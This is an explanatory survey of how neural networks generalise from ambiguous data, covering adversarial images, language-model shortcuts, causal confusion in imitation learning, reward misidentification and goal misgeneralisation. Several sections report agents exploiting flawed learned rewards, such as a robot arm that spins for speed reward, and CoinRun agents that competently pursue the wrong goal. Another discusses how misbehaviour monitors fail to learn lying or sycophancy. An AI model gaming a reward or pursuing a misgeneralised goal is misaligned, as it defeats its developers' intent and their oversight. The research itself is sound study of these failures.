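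Further experiments gave people harder alternatives. The network had labelled one image, which contained a bright orange curve, "volcano". People had to choose between a volcano, a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, all of which can contain such a curve. Across ten such images, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. With random alternatives, people had apparently used colour and curvature to rule out unlikely labels, whereas the network had picked one label out of 1,000 with more than 99% confidence. For newly made images resembling television static, people agreed with the network no more often than chance.

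Most of these images had visible patterns. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could decipher tiny changes spread across a whole photograph, but argued that this inability might reflect the limits of eyesight rather than a difference in how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that the same method produced both readable and unreadable images, which the limits of eyesight alone do not explain.

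Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two copies of one photograph, such as an omelette, with tiny changes that altered one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had unlimited time to decide which looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. When no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255, people chose the intended copy 52% of the time. A network that was not used to make the changes did so 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was small but reliable, and it grew with the size of the change. People were not simply picking the more distorted copy, because their choices between the same two copies differed depending on the question.

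People can therefore perceive at least some of these features to some degree. The features are still alien in a weaker sense, because people have no concept for them and give them almost no weight. How alien they are also depends on the network. People found changes made with a transformer more convincing than those made with a convolutional network, and the transformer's changes tended to follow the edges of objects.

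### Agreement that fails under search

If the mismatch comes from training on single, fixed pictures, processing pictures more as humans do might remove it. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) gave a classifier each picture at four resolutions at once, with random noise and small shifts inspired by eye movements. They also combined the guesses of several layers, because they had found that when an altered picture of a dog makes a network answer "car", the middle layers still contain mostly dog-like information.

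Fort and Lakshminarayanan's best model without adversarial training was about 72% accurate on adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images, and the changes that fooled it looked meaningful to people. They proposed that a model whose adversarial images typically make sense to people will also be hard to fool.

A more thorough test by Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, did not support this. They trained the classifier from its public code. Accuracy under attack fell from 62% in the standard test to 11% in theirs, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Some of the changes that caused errors were interpretable, such as a cat that became slightly more dog-like, but others were not. Processing a picture at several resolutions may make a network's features more human-like, but it did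 not remove the features people cannot interpret.

The same classifier was right on 89% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. Ordinary tests sample pictures without searching for failures, so a network can do well on them even if a small change to nearly any picture would make it fail. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore distinguish agreement in most cases, which ordinary tests can measure, from agreement in all cases, which has to be tested by actively searching for failures.

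An image classifier can agree with people on natural images and still disagree sharply with them on images optimised to fool it. This matters less for a program that sorts holiday photographs, which may never be given an adversarial image, than for a filter for banned pictures, which some people have a reason to evade.

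## Language models trained on ambiguous data

Text suits this kind of experiment better than photographs do, because a researcher can write sentences in which two features always agree and then others in which they don't. But a language model is already biased towards some features when the experiment begins. Developers first pretrain it on a large amount of general text, usually by having it predict missing or upcoming words, and then fine-tune it for a particular task. When two rules fit the fine-tuning data equally well, pretraining may determine which one the model learns.

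### Guessing from shared words

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and judges whether the first implies the second. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or just by noticing that every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. The two rules give different answers if the first sentence is instead "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge.

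McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, had learned the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made only of its words. They found 2,158 pairs in the MNLI training data that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. A model may learn little from the exceptions. In 133 of them, only the first sentence contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can handle them with a separate rule about negation.

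HANS is a set of 30,000 sentence pairs, built from templates, that tests whether models use shortcuts to judge if one sentence implies another. It targets three shortcuts: assuming that a sentence implies anything made from its own words, any unbroken string of those words, or any complete phrase or clause inside it. These shortcuts give the right answer for half of the pairs. Four models, including BERT, one of the best language models of the time, were almost always right on that half but mostly scored below 10% on the other. Guessing would give about 50%, so these results suggest that the models consistently applied a wrong rule.

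BERT did somewhat better than the other models on some kinds of sentence. It correctly classified 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but none of the pairs where the only difference was that the subject and object swapped places. Earlier work had found that BERT does well on grammatical tasks that require telling a subject from an object, so McCoy and colleagues attributed much of the failure to the training data. Model design also mattered, since one model that received each sentence's grammatical structure as part of its input did better on some pairs than two others trained on the same data. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data also reduced the errors.

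### How much text it takes to prefer grammar

MNLI contains some counterexamples to the shortcuts, so it is not fully ambiguous. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used training data with no counterexamples in *Learning Which Features Matter*. Their test, MSGS, pairs four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 tasks. In one task, every training sentence labelled 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while sentences labelled 0 have neither property. Each test sentence has exactly one of the two properties.

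The score is the correlation between a model's answers and the answers the linguistic rule gives. It is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic feature and −1 if it always follows the surface feature. If the model departs from the linguistic rule equally often on each of the two labels, the score equals 2p − 1, where p is the share of sentences on which it follows that rule. A score of 0.5 then means that the model follows the linguistic feature 75% of the time.

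Before comparing two features, the researchers checked that a model could learn each one alone. They pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and also tested the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. Most versions could learn most of the features, even after little pretraining. But when both features fitted the data, all the versions pretrained on up to 1 billion words generally followed the surface feature. Only the public version showed a fairly consistent bias towards the linguistic feature, and it still followed the surface feature much of the time.

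Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a small share of the training sentences with ones that only the linguistic rule labels correctly, and looked for the point at which a model's preference switched.

| Words of pretraining | Share of clarifying examples needed for the switch |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1%, the most they tried |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
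| About 30 billion | Little or none |

Models learn to detect a grammatical feature long before they tend to use it. Among the surface features, they rarely relied on sentence length but strongly preferred a rule based on title case. The public version of RoBERTa had learned from more varied sources as well as more text, so the amount of text may not explain all of its advantage.

Developers can also choose the earlier text to aim for a particular outcome. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they first train on different documents about their intended behaviour.

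### Following a rule or matching examples

MSGS measures which of two features a model prefers, but a model can also use both. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) borrows a test from psychology to study this. A learner sees a green diamond labelled "dax" and a purple circle labelled "fep", so a green circle could be either. The learner then sees a purple diamond that is also a fep. Feps come in both shapes, so shape can't determine the label, and the green circle must be a dax.

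A learner that looks for the smallest rule that fits reasons this way. One that goes by overall similarity to the examples it has seen remains undecided, because the purple diamond has nothing in common with a green circle. Psychologists call these rule-based and exemplar-based generalisation, and have found both in people.

Dasgupta and colleagues ran a version of the test on film reviews. The label was whether the review was positive or negative, and the irrelevant feature was whether it contained the word "film". In the table, positive reviews containing "film" are the group missing from training.

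| Reviews in the training data | Accuracy on the missing group |
|---|---|
| Positive without "film", negative with "film" | 19.7% |
| Positive and negative, all without "film" | 84% |
| Positive without "film", negative both with and without it | 30.1% |

The first row is an ordinary cue-conflict test, and the network mostly relied on the word. The comparison between the other two rows is more surprising. In both cases the training data include negative reviews without "film", which contradict the rule that reviews without the word are positive. A network that had learned to judge sentiment from the second row's reviews would not have needed to change its rule when given the extra reviews in the third. Adding them cut its accuracy by 54 percentage points, so the network had learned something about sentiment but still relied partly on the word.

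More varied training data can make generalisation worse if one combination of features is still missing. For example, a network was trained to tell men from women using photographs of faces that included no blond men. It correctly classified 75% of blond men when the training data also contained no blond women, but only 60% when blond women were included.

The network for film reviews was a small LSTM, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that pretraining can give a network a very different inductive bias, including rule-like behaviour that researchers once thought required explicit symbols. The LSTM's results may therefore be weak evidence about modern language models.

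### Spanish code and English prose

Each of these studies compares a handful of features. A 2026 study compared 37 features to test whether each has a general strength that predicts which rule a model will learn. Its main example is a classifier meant to tell code from prose but trained only on Spanish code and English prose.

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | In training, with the label X | Not in training. A rule about language gives X, a rule about code gives Y |
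| **English** | Not in training. A rule about language gives Y, a rule about code gives X | In training, with the label Y |

The researcher fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to read a passage and answer X or Y. The prompt did not explain what X and Y meant. On the two combinations missing from the training data, the model sorted passages by language.

To measure how decisively one feature wins, the researcher used log-odds. If a model gives an answer the probability p, the log-odds of that answer are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and grows as the model becomes more confident. For two features A and B, the feature difference is

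D(A, B) = average log-odds, over the two unseen cells, of the answer that fits A

Suppose the model gives X a probability of 0.99 on Spanish prose and Y a probability of 0.9 on English code. The log-odds of these language-based answers are ln(99) = 4.6 and ln(9) = 2.2. The feature difference between language and code is their average, 3.4. A negative value would mean that the model had learned to recognise code instead.

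The researcher then gave each feature a single number s, its strength, chosen so that

D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

Chess ratings work similarly. Each player has one number, and the gap between two players' numbers predicts the result. The approximation is a substantial claim about how models learn, because it implies that the gaps between features add up. If language beats code by 3.4 and code beats another feature by 2, language should beat that feature by about 5.4, even if nobody has trained a model on that pair.

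The 37 features ranged from writing in capitals to giving harmful advice. They form 666 pairs, and suitable passages could be written for 663. Each pair can be combined in two ways (Spanish code and English prose, or English code and Spanish prose), which makes 1,326 contests. To test the ratings, the researcher left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to all the others and predicted the missing result. The predicted winner was correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuned models and 96.5% with linear probes trained on the same passages.

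For the probes, the ratings have a fairly simple explanation. Suppose a passage's average activations are a fixed baseline plus one vector for its language (a for Spanish, −a for English) and one for its type (b for code, −b for prose). The two training classes are then centred on a + b and −a − b, so the probe measures how far a passage lies in the direction a + b. For Spanish prose, which sits at a − b, the reading is

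(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

The probe follows language if language shifts the activations further than code does. This is the same calculation as before, where features of size 3 and 1 gave a total of 9 − 1. One number per feature is enough because each feature's strength is the squared length of its vector. Real activations are messier, so the relation is only approximate.

This account fits fine-tuned models less well. For example, a single planted string of random characters influenced fine-tuning far more than its effect on the average activations would suggest. The researcher suspected that fine-tuning makes better use of cues that occur in only one place, but could not establish the cause.

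### Lying is a weak feature

Features that run through a whole passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits, were among the strongest. Lying, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken claim), harmfulness and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. Even extreme examples of these weak features made little difference. In a test of emotional tone against lying, one passage attributed the tides to clockwork engines under the Atlantic and contained no true sentences, but the classifier sorted it by its flat tone, with odds of about 270 to 1.

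Ambiguous training data is a practical problem for anyone who trains a classifier to catch a model misbehaving. Real examples of misbehaviour are scarce and often share some other feature. If every sycophantic answer in the training data is a reply to a user seeking approval, the classifier may learn to detect such users and miss sycophancy towards everyone else.

One remedy is to tell the model which feature to use. When the prompt described the intended feature and told the model to ignore everything else, fine-tuned models usually relied more on that feature, including in most cases where they had previously favoured a competing one. However, they relied less on some of the strongest features when the prompt named them. Probe results barely changed, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have affected how the model processed it. Naming a feature apparently changes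 the model's answer more than it changes the activations the probe uses.

The researcher repeated the tests of safety-related features on Qwen3.6-27B, which is about 16 times as large. All these features became stronger in fine-tuning, most clearly harmfulness, but as a group they remained fairly weak. Naming them in the prompt worked well at this size, even for lying. So part of the problem may disappear in larger models, at least for developers who can describe what they are looking for.

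Another remedy is to add one of the missing combinations to the training data with the correct label. For the code classifier, this could mean adding English code, so that only Spanish prose is missing. The extra examples shifted the model towards the intended feature for nearly every pair of competing features, and in 69% of cases the model then handled the combination still missing from training correctly. The remedy generally failed when the strengths of the two features differed by more than about 12.7, which happened mainly with safety-related features such as lying.

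Giving each feature a single strength score does not explain some of the results. A model trained on confident, happy passages and hedged, sad ones learned to sort by mood, but a model trained on confident, sad passages and hedged, happy ones sorted by confidence. If only strength mattered, both models would have used the same feature. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every input. Repeating such a run sometimes changed which feature the model used.

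The ranking for fine-tuning was similar in four other language models, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.92, so it is unlikely to be specific to one model. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the passages and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the labels, so an unnoticed pattern in Haiku's writing could have affected many contests at once. The researcher regarded this as the biggest concern. AI agents also did most of the experimental work, and their code was not reviewed in detail. The researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being right.

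### Sentence structure as a clue to the subject

Accidental cues also affect models that write answers instead of choosing a label. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* demonstrates this with facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a city belongs to or who directed a film. The researchers divided the facts into four subject areas and gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern, meaning a sequence of parts of speech. They used neutral wording, such as "X has a fundamental association with Y", which did not indicate the subject area. They then fine-tuned three sizes of the language model OLMo-2 on these sentences and tested them with the usual pattern and with a pattern from another subject area.

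| Wording of the test sentence | Accuracy with the usual pattern | Accuracy with another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Opposites | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words of the right type | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

These figures are for the largest version, which has 13 billion weights. The smaller versions lost about as much accuracy when the original wording appeared in the wrong pattern.

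The row for opposites shows that the model still completed the sentence with the usual partner 93% of the time when the key words were replaced with their opposites, even though this changes or destroys the sentence's meaning. The model had evidently tied the facts to the sentence structure, because accuracy fell sharply when the pattern changed. The 93% result alone could also mean that the model had memorised which names go together and ignored the words between them, but memorised pairs would have survived a change of pattern.

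The paper's best-known example is the question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", to which a model replies "France". The question is nonsense but has the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?". This example is not typical, since the fine-tuned models usually did not give the expected answer when the words were random.

The evidence from off-the-shelf models is mixed. When OLMo-2-7B judged the sentiment of tweets, its accuracy on reworded prompts fell from 0.85 to 0.48 when the prompt had a pattern from another kind of task. Llama-4-Maverick, a larger model from Meta, scored 0.33 with or without such a pattern. When judging whether one sentence implies another, it lost only 3 percentage points.

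### Instructions that never vary

In all these experiments, two features of the input compete. A model can also learn to ignore part of the input because that part never changes during training. Suppose every prompt in a training set asks for an answer in English, and every answer is in English. The data fit both the rule "use the language the prompt asks for" and the rule "always use English".

Xu, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs generalize when we do training that is intuitively compatible*, ran many experiments of this kind, mostly on a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. Before training, the model followed both the training instruction and the different instruction reserved for the test. Although the training rewarded something the model already did, afterwards it often stopped following the test instruction.

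| Instruction during training | Instruction in the test | Did the trained habit override the test instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in English | Answer in Spanish | Yes |
| Answer in Spanish | Answer in English | No |
| Answer in English, French or German, chosen at random | Answer in Spanish | No |
| Answer in English, British English or Scottish English, chosen at random | Answer in Spanish | Yes |
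| Mention plants | Mention animals | Yes |
| Mention elephants | Mention cats | No |

In another experiment, a model was trained with prompts to answer maths problems correctly. When prompted at test time to play a careless student and make at least one mistake, it kept answering correctly.

Varied training examples made models much less likely to follow a habit from training instead of the instruction. A model that had to use a language tag to choose between English, French and German also followed the tag for Spanish. Training on three varieties of English did not have this effect, presumably because a model can produce English every time and mostly ignore the tag. Models most reliably followed the habit over the instruction when the prompt contained a switch, such as "if the flag is 0, do this, otherwise do that", and the switch had the same setting throughout training.

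Xu and colleagues compared several training methods and found that fine-tuning on another model's answers to the same prompts produced the fixed habit most often. Before this training, both models followed the test instruction when asked, so the habit did not come from either of them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's good answers, and fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers also produced the habit, but less often. Mixing in ordinary instruction-following examples did not prevent it, even when they made up 90% of the data.

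A commenter proposed a less interesting explanation, that fine-tuning a model on its own answers may make it worse at following instructions of every kind, including requests for Spanish. In an experiment by the company Thinking Machines, this kind of training lowered a Qwen model's score on a general test of following instructions.

The researchers replied that the habit also appeared at low learning rates (small weight changes per step), where they saw no such general decline. At first they had counted a result only if the model kept more than 90% of its original score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They then required the same on a set of olympiad problems and on FollowBench, a test of following instructions. Their main conclusions held, and training a model on its own answers looked more effective than before. These results rule out a general collapse, but a model can lose almost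 a tenth of its score and still pass, so the tests can't fully exclude a milder decline that happens to affect some instructions more than others.

It is less clear why the habit forms. One suggestion comes from simple linear models. If an input never varies in training, a penalty on large weights can remove its influence without increasing the training error. A language model might lose its ability to read the flag in the same way. But it would then be puzzling that the model keeps many other abilities that the training doesn't use. The researchers doubt that any short theory will cover all their results, because so much depends on wording. In one test, inoculation prompting (asking for bad behaviour during training so that it stays out of normal use) failed simply because the instruction was phrased as a flag.

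Researchers did not choose the settings for these experiments at random, so the results can't show how often ordinary fine-tuning has such effects. The learned habit in these cases resembles the training examples, but in emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples changes a model's behaviour much more broadly.

### Two multiplication tables

Pretraining makes it hard to separate the effect of the ambiguous data from the effect of earlier training text. Researchers avoided this problem by training small networks from scratch on abstract algebra. A finite group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, like adding hours on a clock face. Its multiplication table lists all the results. The researchers chose pairs of groups whose tables agree in somewhat more than half of their entries, and trained networks only on the matching entries.

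In one experiment, 10,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights were trained on entries shared by the tables of two groups with 24 elements each. About 6.5% completed one group's table and 0.5% completed the other's. The remaining 93% learned the training entries but matched neither table elsewhere. Their answers varied widely and were generally not a mixture of the two tables. This outcome would not show up in a classifier with only two possible answers, like the one for cows and camels.

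The researchers expected networks to learn the simpler group more often, and found some support for this. Networks that completed the more popular table tended to have smaller weights and to score lower on a measure of how complex their learned solution was. However, many networks that matched neither table scored just as low, perhaps because they had learned a simple rule that nobody had thought of. The researchers found no measure of a group's complexity that predicted which table more networks would complete.

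They also took networks that had learned a complete table and trained them further on only the shared entries. About 7% began to get some of the other entries wrong, while still getting every shared entry right. As in the experiments with language tags, training a model on data that matched its existing behaviour could still change its behaviour on other inputs.

What a model learns from ambiguous data can also vary more for some network designs than for others. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* used a task that a model can solve either by counting or by a hierarchical rule. LSTMs consistently learned the hierarchical rule. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, learned different rules depending on the random seed and training settings. A single fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence about which rule a dataset favours.

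### Test sets with the same shortcut

Developers test their models on data from a different source more often than they build a grid of matching and conflicting features, which few do. They treat a good score on the new data as evidence that the model has learned the task. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) checked whether such tests reveal shortcuts in models that answer questions by finding a phrase in a passage.

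All the models had trained on SQuAD, a popular collection of questions. Earlier research had found that such models use several shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase near words from the question. For each shortcut, the researchers split held-out SQuAD questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, and measured how much less accurate each model was on the second group. They then ranked the models from least to most reliant on shortcuts, and compared this ranking with the ranking from each test set.

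The comparison uses Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

| Test set | Agreement with the ranking by shortcuts | Accuracy lost without shortcuts after training on this set |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
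| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (held-out questions) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Ranking models by their NaturalQuestions scores puts only about 55% of pairs of models in the same order as ranking them by reliance on shortcuts (tau = 0.09), little better than the 50% expected by chance. NaturalQuestions and SearchQA both matched the shortcut ranking less closely than held-out SQuAD questions did, although their questions come from other sources and should in theory be harder to answer with shortcuts. A developer who chose the top model on NaturalQuestions or NewsQA could end up with one that relied on shortcuts 23% more than the best available model.

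The last column shows why testing on data from a new source may not expose a model's shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues trained a new model on each dataset and found that these models learned the same types of shortcut, in two cases about five times as strongly as a model trained on SQuAD. A shortcut that also works in the test set can raise the score of a model that relies on it.

Shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because models learned them strongly from TriviaQA, yet it was still the best test set for exposing them. The researchers suspect that unusual formatting in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions distorts the scores, since a model may fail on these datasets just because the passages look strange. They could also check only the shortcuts documented in earlier work, so a test set that ranks models well on those may still share others with the training data.

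## Causal confusion in agents and reward models

An agent, which is a model that acts in a series of steps, partly determines its own inputs, whereas an image classifier's mistakes do not affect the next photograph it receives. If a self-driving car fails to brake for a pedestrian, its next camera image shows the pedestrian closer. An agent that relies on the wrong feature can therefore get into situations that its training data barely covered, and a low error rate on those data is weak evidence of how it will behave there.

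### A light on the dashboard

Developers often train agents by imitation learning. They record what an expert sees and does, then train a network to predict the expert's action from the expert's view, much as a classifier predicts a label. The trained network is a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of causal confusion. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings, but only one network's input includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. That network learns to brake only when the light is on. Its training error is low because the light is on in almost every frame in which the driver is braking. On the road, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the network never starts braking. The other network has only the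 view through the windscreen, so it learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well.

This is causal confusion, which means treating something that accompanies or results from the right action as the reason for it. An example with invented numbers shows why training can favour it. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, at 10 frames a second, and the expert brakes 10 times for 20 frames each. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only when braking starts or stops, which is 20 frames, or 2%. A policy that watches the road brakes every time the expert does, but starts and stops about a quarter of a second too early or too late, so it is wrong on about 50 frames, or 5%. Copying has the lower error, both on this recording and on similar ones held back for testing. But when the copying policy drives the car itself, it starts off not braking and keeps repeating that action, so it misses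 all 10 stops.

A network could do even better by copying most of the time and checking the road for reasons to change. But once it copies, only 20 frames in 1,000 still produce an error it could use to learn about the road, which is the gradient starvation problem again.

The difference between predicting and intervening can be put in the same numbers. The light in each frame shows whether the expert was braking a moment earlier. It is on in 200 frames, and the expert is still braking in 190 of them. Now suppose someone rewires the light to go on and off at random. The expert ignores it and brakes 20% of the time, whatever it shows. Writing do(light on) for switching the light on from outside,

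p(brake | light on) = 190/200 = 0.95, but p(brake | do(light on)) = 200/1,000 = 0.20

Training on recordings estimates the first probability, but an imitator that drives needs the second, because its own actions now control the light. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, estimating the second kind correctly requires knowing which parts of the observation cause the expert's actions.

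### More information, worse driving

If this account is right, giving an imitator more information can make it perform worse. De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simple control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the network's input. In the games, it appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. The networks and expert demonstrations were otherwise the same. All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network given the previous action predicted the expert's moves more accurately but played worse.

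They found the same pattern in earlier results by Wang and colleagues, who had trained driving policies in a realistic video game, some with a record of the car's recent positions and some without.

| | With recent positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

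The figures for interventions and collisions varied a lot between runs. A record of positions also contains much more than the last action, so this table shows a symptom of causal confusion but does not establish the cause. The Atari experiments are better evidence because they added only the previous action.

Their remedy is to test which parts of the observation matter. They first split the observation into separate variables, using a second network for images. They then train one policy network while hiding random subsets of the variables, so that it learns to imitate the expert from any subset. Finally, they let the policy act with different subsets and record the total reward, or ask the expert what to do in the situations where the policy's actions differ most between subsets. With 30 variables there are about a billion subsets, so they estimate a score for each variable instead of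 trying every combination.

On the two control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to recover most of the lost performance, and the method selected the true causes. DAgger, the usual remedy, has the expert label the situations the imitator reaches, and it needed hundreds of labels on one task and tens of thousands on the other. But asking the expert did not help in the Atari games, and performance fell when the researchers scrambled the variables so that each one mixed causes with correlates. The researchers had also planted the correlate themselves, and they describe these settings as simpler than real driving.

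Later methods require less from the expert. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, a 2020 paper on imitators that repeat the previous action, assumes that the previous action is the misleading variable. Its method can therefore train the imitator entirely from recordings, without trial runs. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) change the system's starting state to identify which variables to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a variable that influences the expert.

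No general solution to causal confusion had emerged by late 2026. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several versions of the problem in driving and robotics. A driving policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. General-purpose robot policies tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Each version had needed either its own fix or expensive expert help during training, and nobody had shown that a fix for one version works for another.

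The same paper mentions earlier work that rejects the causal explanation and attributes the failure to covariate shift, a change in how often each kind of input occurs. Both explanations fit the invented example. A frame with a pedestrian ahead and the light off occurs only 10 times in the recording, at the start of each stop. When the copying policy drives, every frame with a pedestrian ahead has the light off. This shift causes the failure, but only because the policy relies on the light. DAgger works under either explanation because it collects more of these frames, labelled with the correct action.

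### Learning what people prefer

Reinforcement learning replaces the expert with a reward. The agent tries actions, receives a number for how well it did, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. For many tasks nobody can write down a formula for the reward, so developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of attempts. If r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards the model gives to attempts A and B, it predicts that a person will prefer B with probability

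e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

With totals of 1 and 3, for example, this is 0.88. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the choices people made.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied what happens when an agent maximises such a reward. They used simulated robots and tasks with a known true reward, and generated the preferences from that reward instead of collecting them from people. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons. They trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true one.

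| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of agent trained on learned reward | Success of agent trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Each reward model scored its own agent's poor behaviour above the successful agent's behaviour, so the learned rewards caused the failures, not the agents' training. In the reaching task, the poor behaviour scored 45.0 and the successful behaviour scored 3.4.

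In the feeding robot's training data, almost all the attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front, so moving it further in that direction nearly always went with a better result. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, and gave a higher reward for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Hiding irrelevant variables did not fix this task, because the reward should depend on the spoon's position.

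It did help the reaching robot, which had learned to fold its arm and spin. In the training data, fast movement was very slightly correlated with high reward, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. This was harmless at ordinary speeds, but an agent searching for reward could move so fast that the small weight produced a large reward. The agent did worse when the reward model's input included a larger number of irrelevant variables.

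The itching task bears more directly on human concepts. A scratch requires touching the right place, moving far enough from the last point of contact and not pressing too hard. The reward model's inputs included all this information, but it did not learn the combination even with more data and larger networks. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a variable that recorded whether the robot had scratched.

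Accuracy on held-out comparisons predicted the agents' behaviour poorly throughout. Some kinds of noise in the preferences left this accuracy unchanged or raised it, but the agents did far worse. One model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well, so it finds a reward model's errors much as a search for adversarial images finds a classifier's. These reward models were tiny, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, so the success rates are weak evidence about the reward models that developers use for large language models.

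### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is perfect. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and pits to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

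In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that fitted the training data but is not the intended one. This differs from an ordinary loss of ability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes.

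Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path. The first is that the agent was heading for a goal, averaged over all the goals it might have, and the second is that it followed a fixed rule with no goal, averaged over many such rules. An agent misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low and the first explanation makes its path more probable than the second does. In a small grid world, this test correctly classified an agent that walked to the goal's old position as goal-directed, and correctly classified an agent that got stuck when it started from a new position as not goal-directed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

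Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. A few counterexamples are not always enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the corner region in which the cheese could appear. The agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, even though this no longer reliably led to the cheese.

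Other agents learned other substitutes:

- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour over shape, like many of the image networks.
- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training but plentiful in the test, where the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although it needed only half.

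The CoinRun agent's goal could have been to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. To separate the two, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The training method also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimate was highest just before the wall and hardly changed when a coin was visible. Although the two networks were trained together on the same reward, they had learned different wrong goals, the agent to move right and the critic to reach the wall.

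### Was there a right goal to learn?

One objection is that calling one of these goals a mistake only expresses what the designers had in mind, because running to the end of the training levels earned exactly the same reward as getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues largely accept this. They write that the training data in CoinRun and the mazes do not determine the goal, so failure is unavoidable if the agent's inductive bias differs from the designers' intentions. For the yellow line, they call the result misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted lines.

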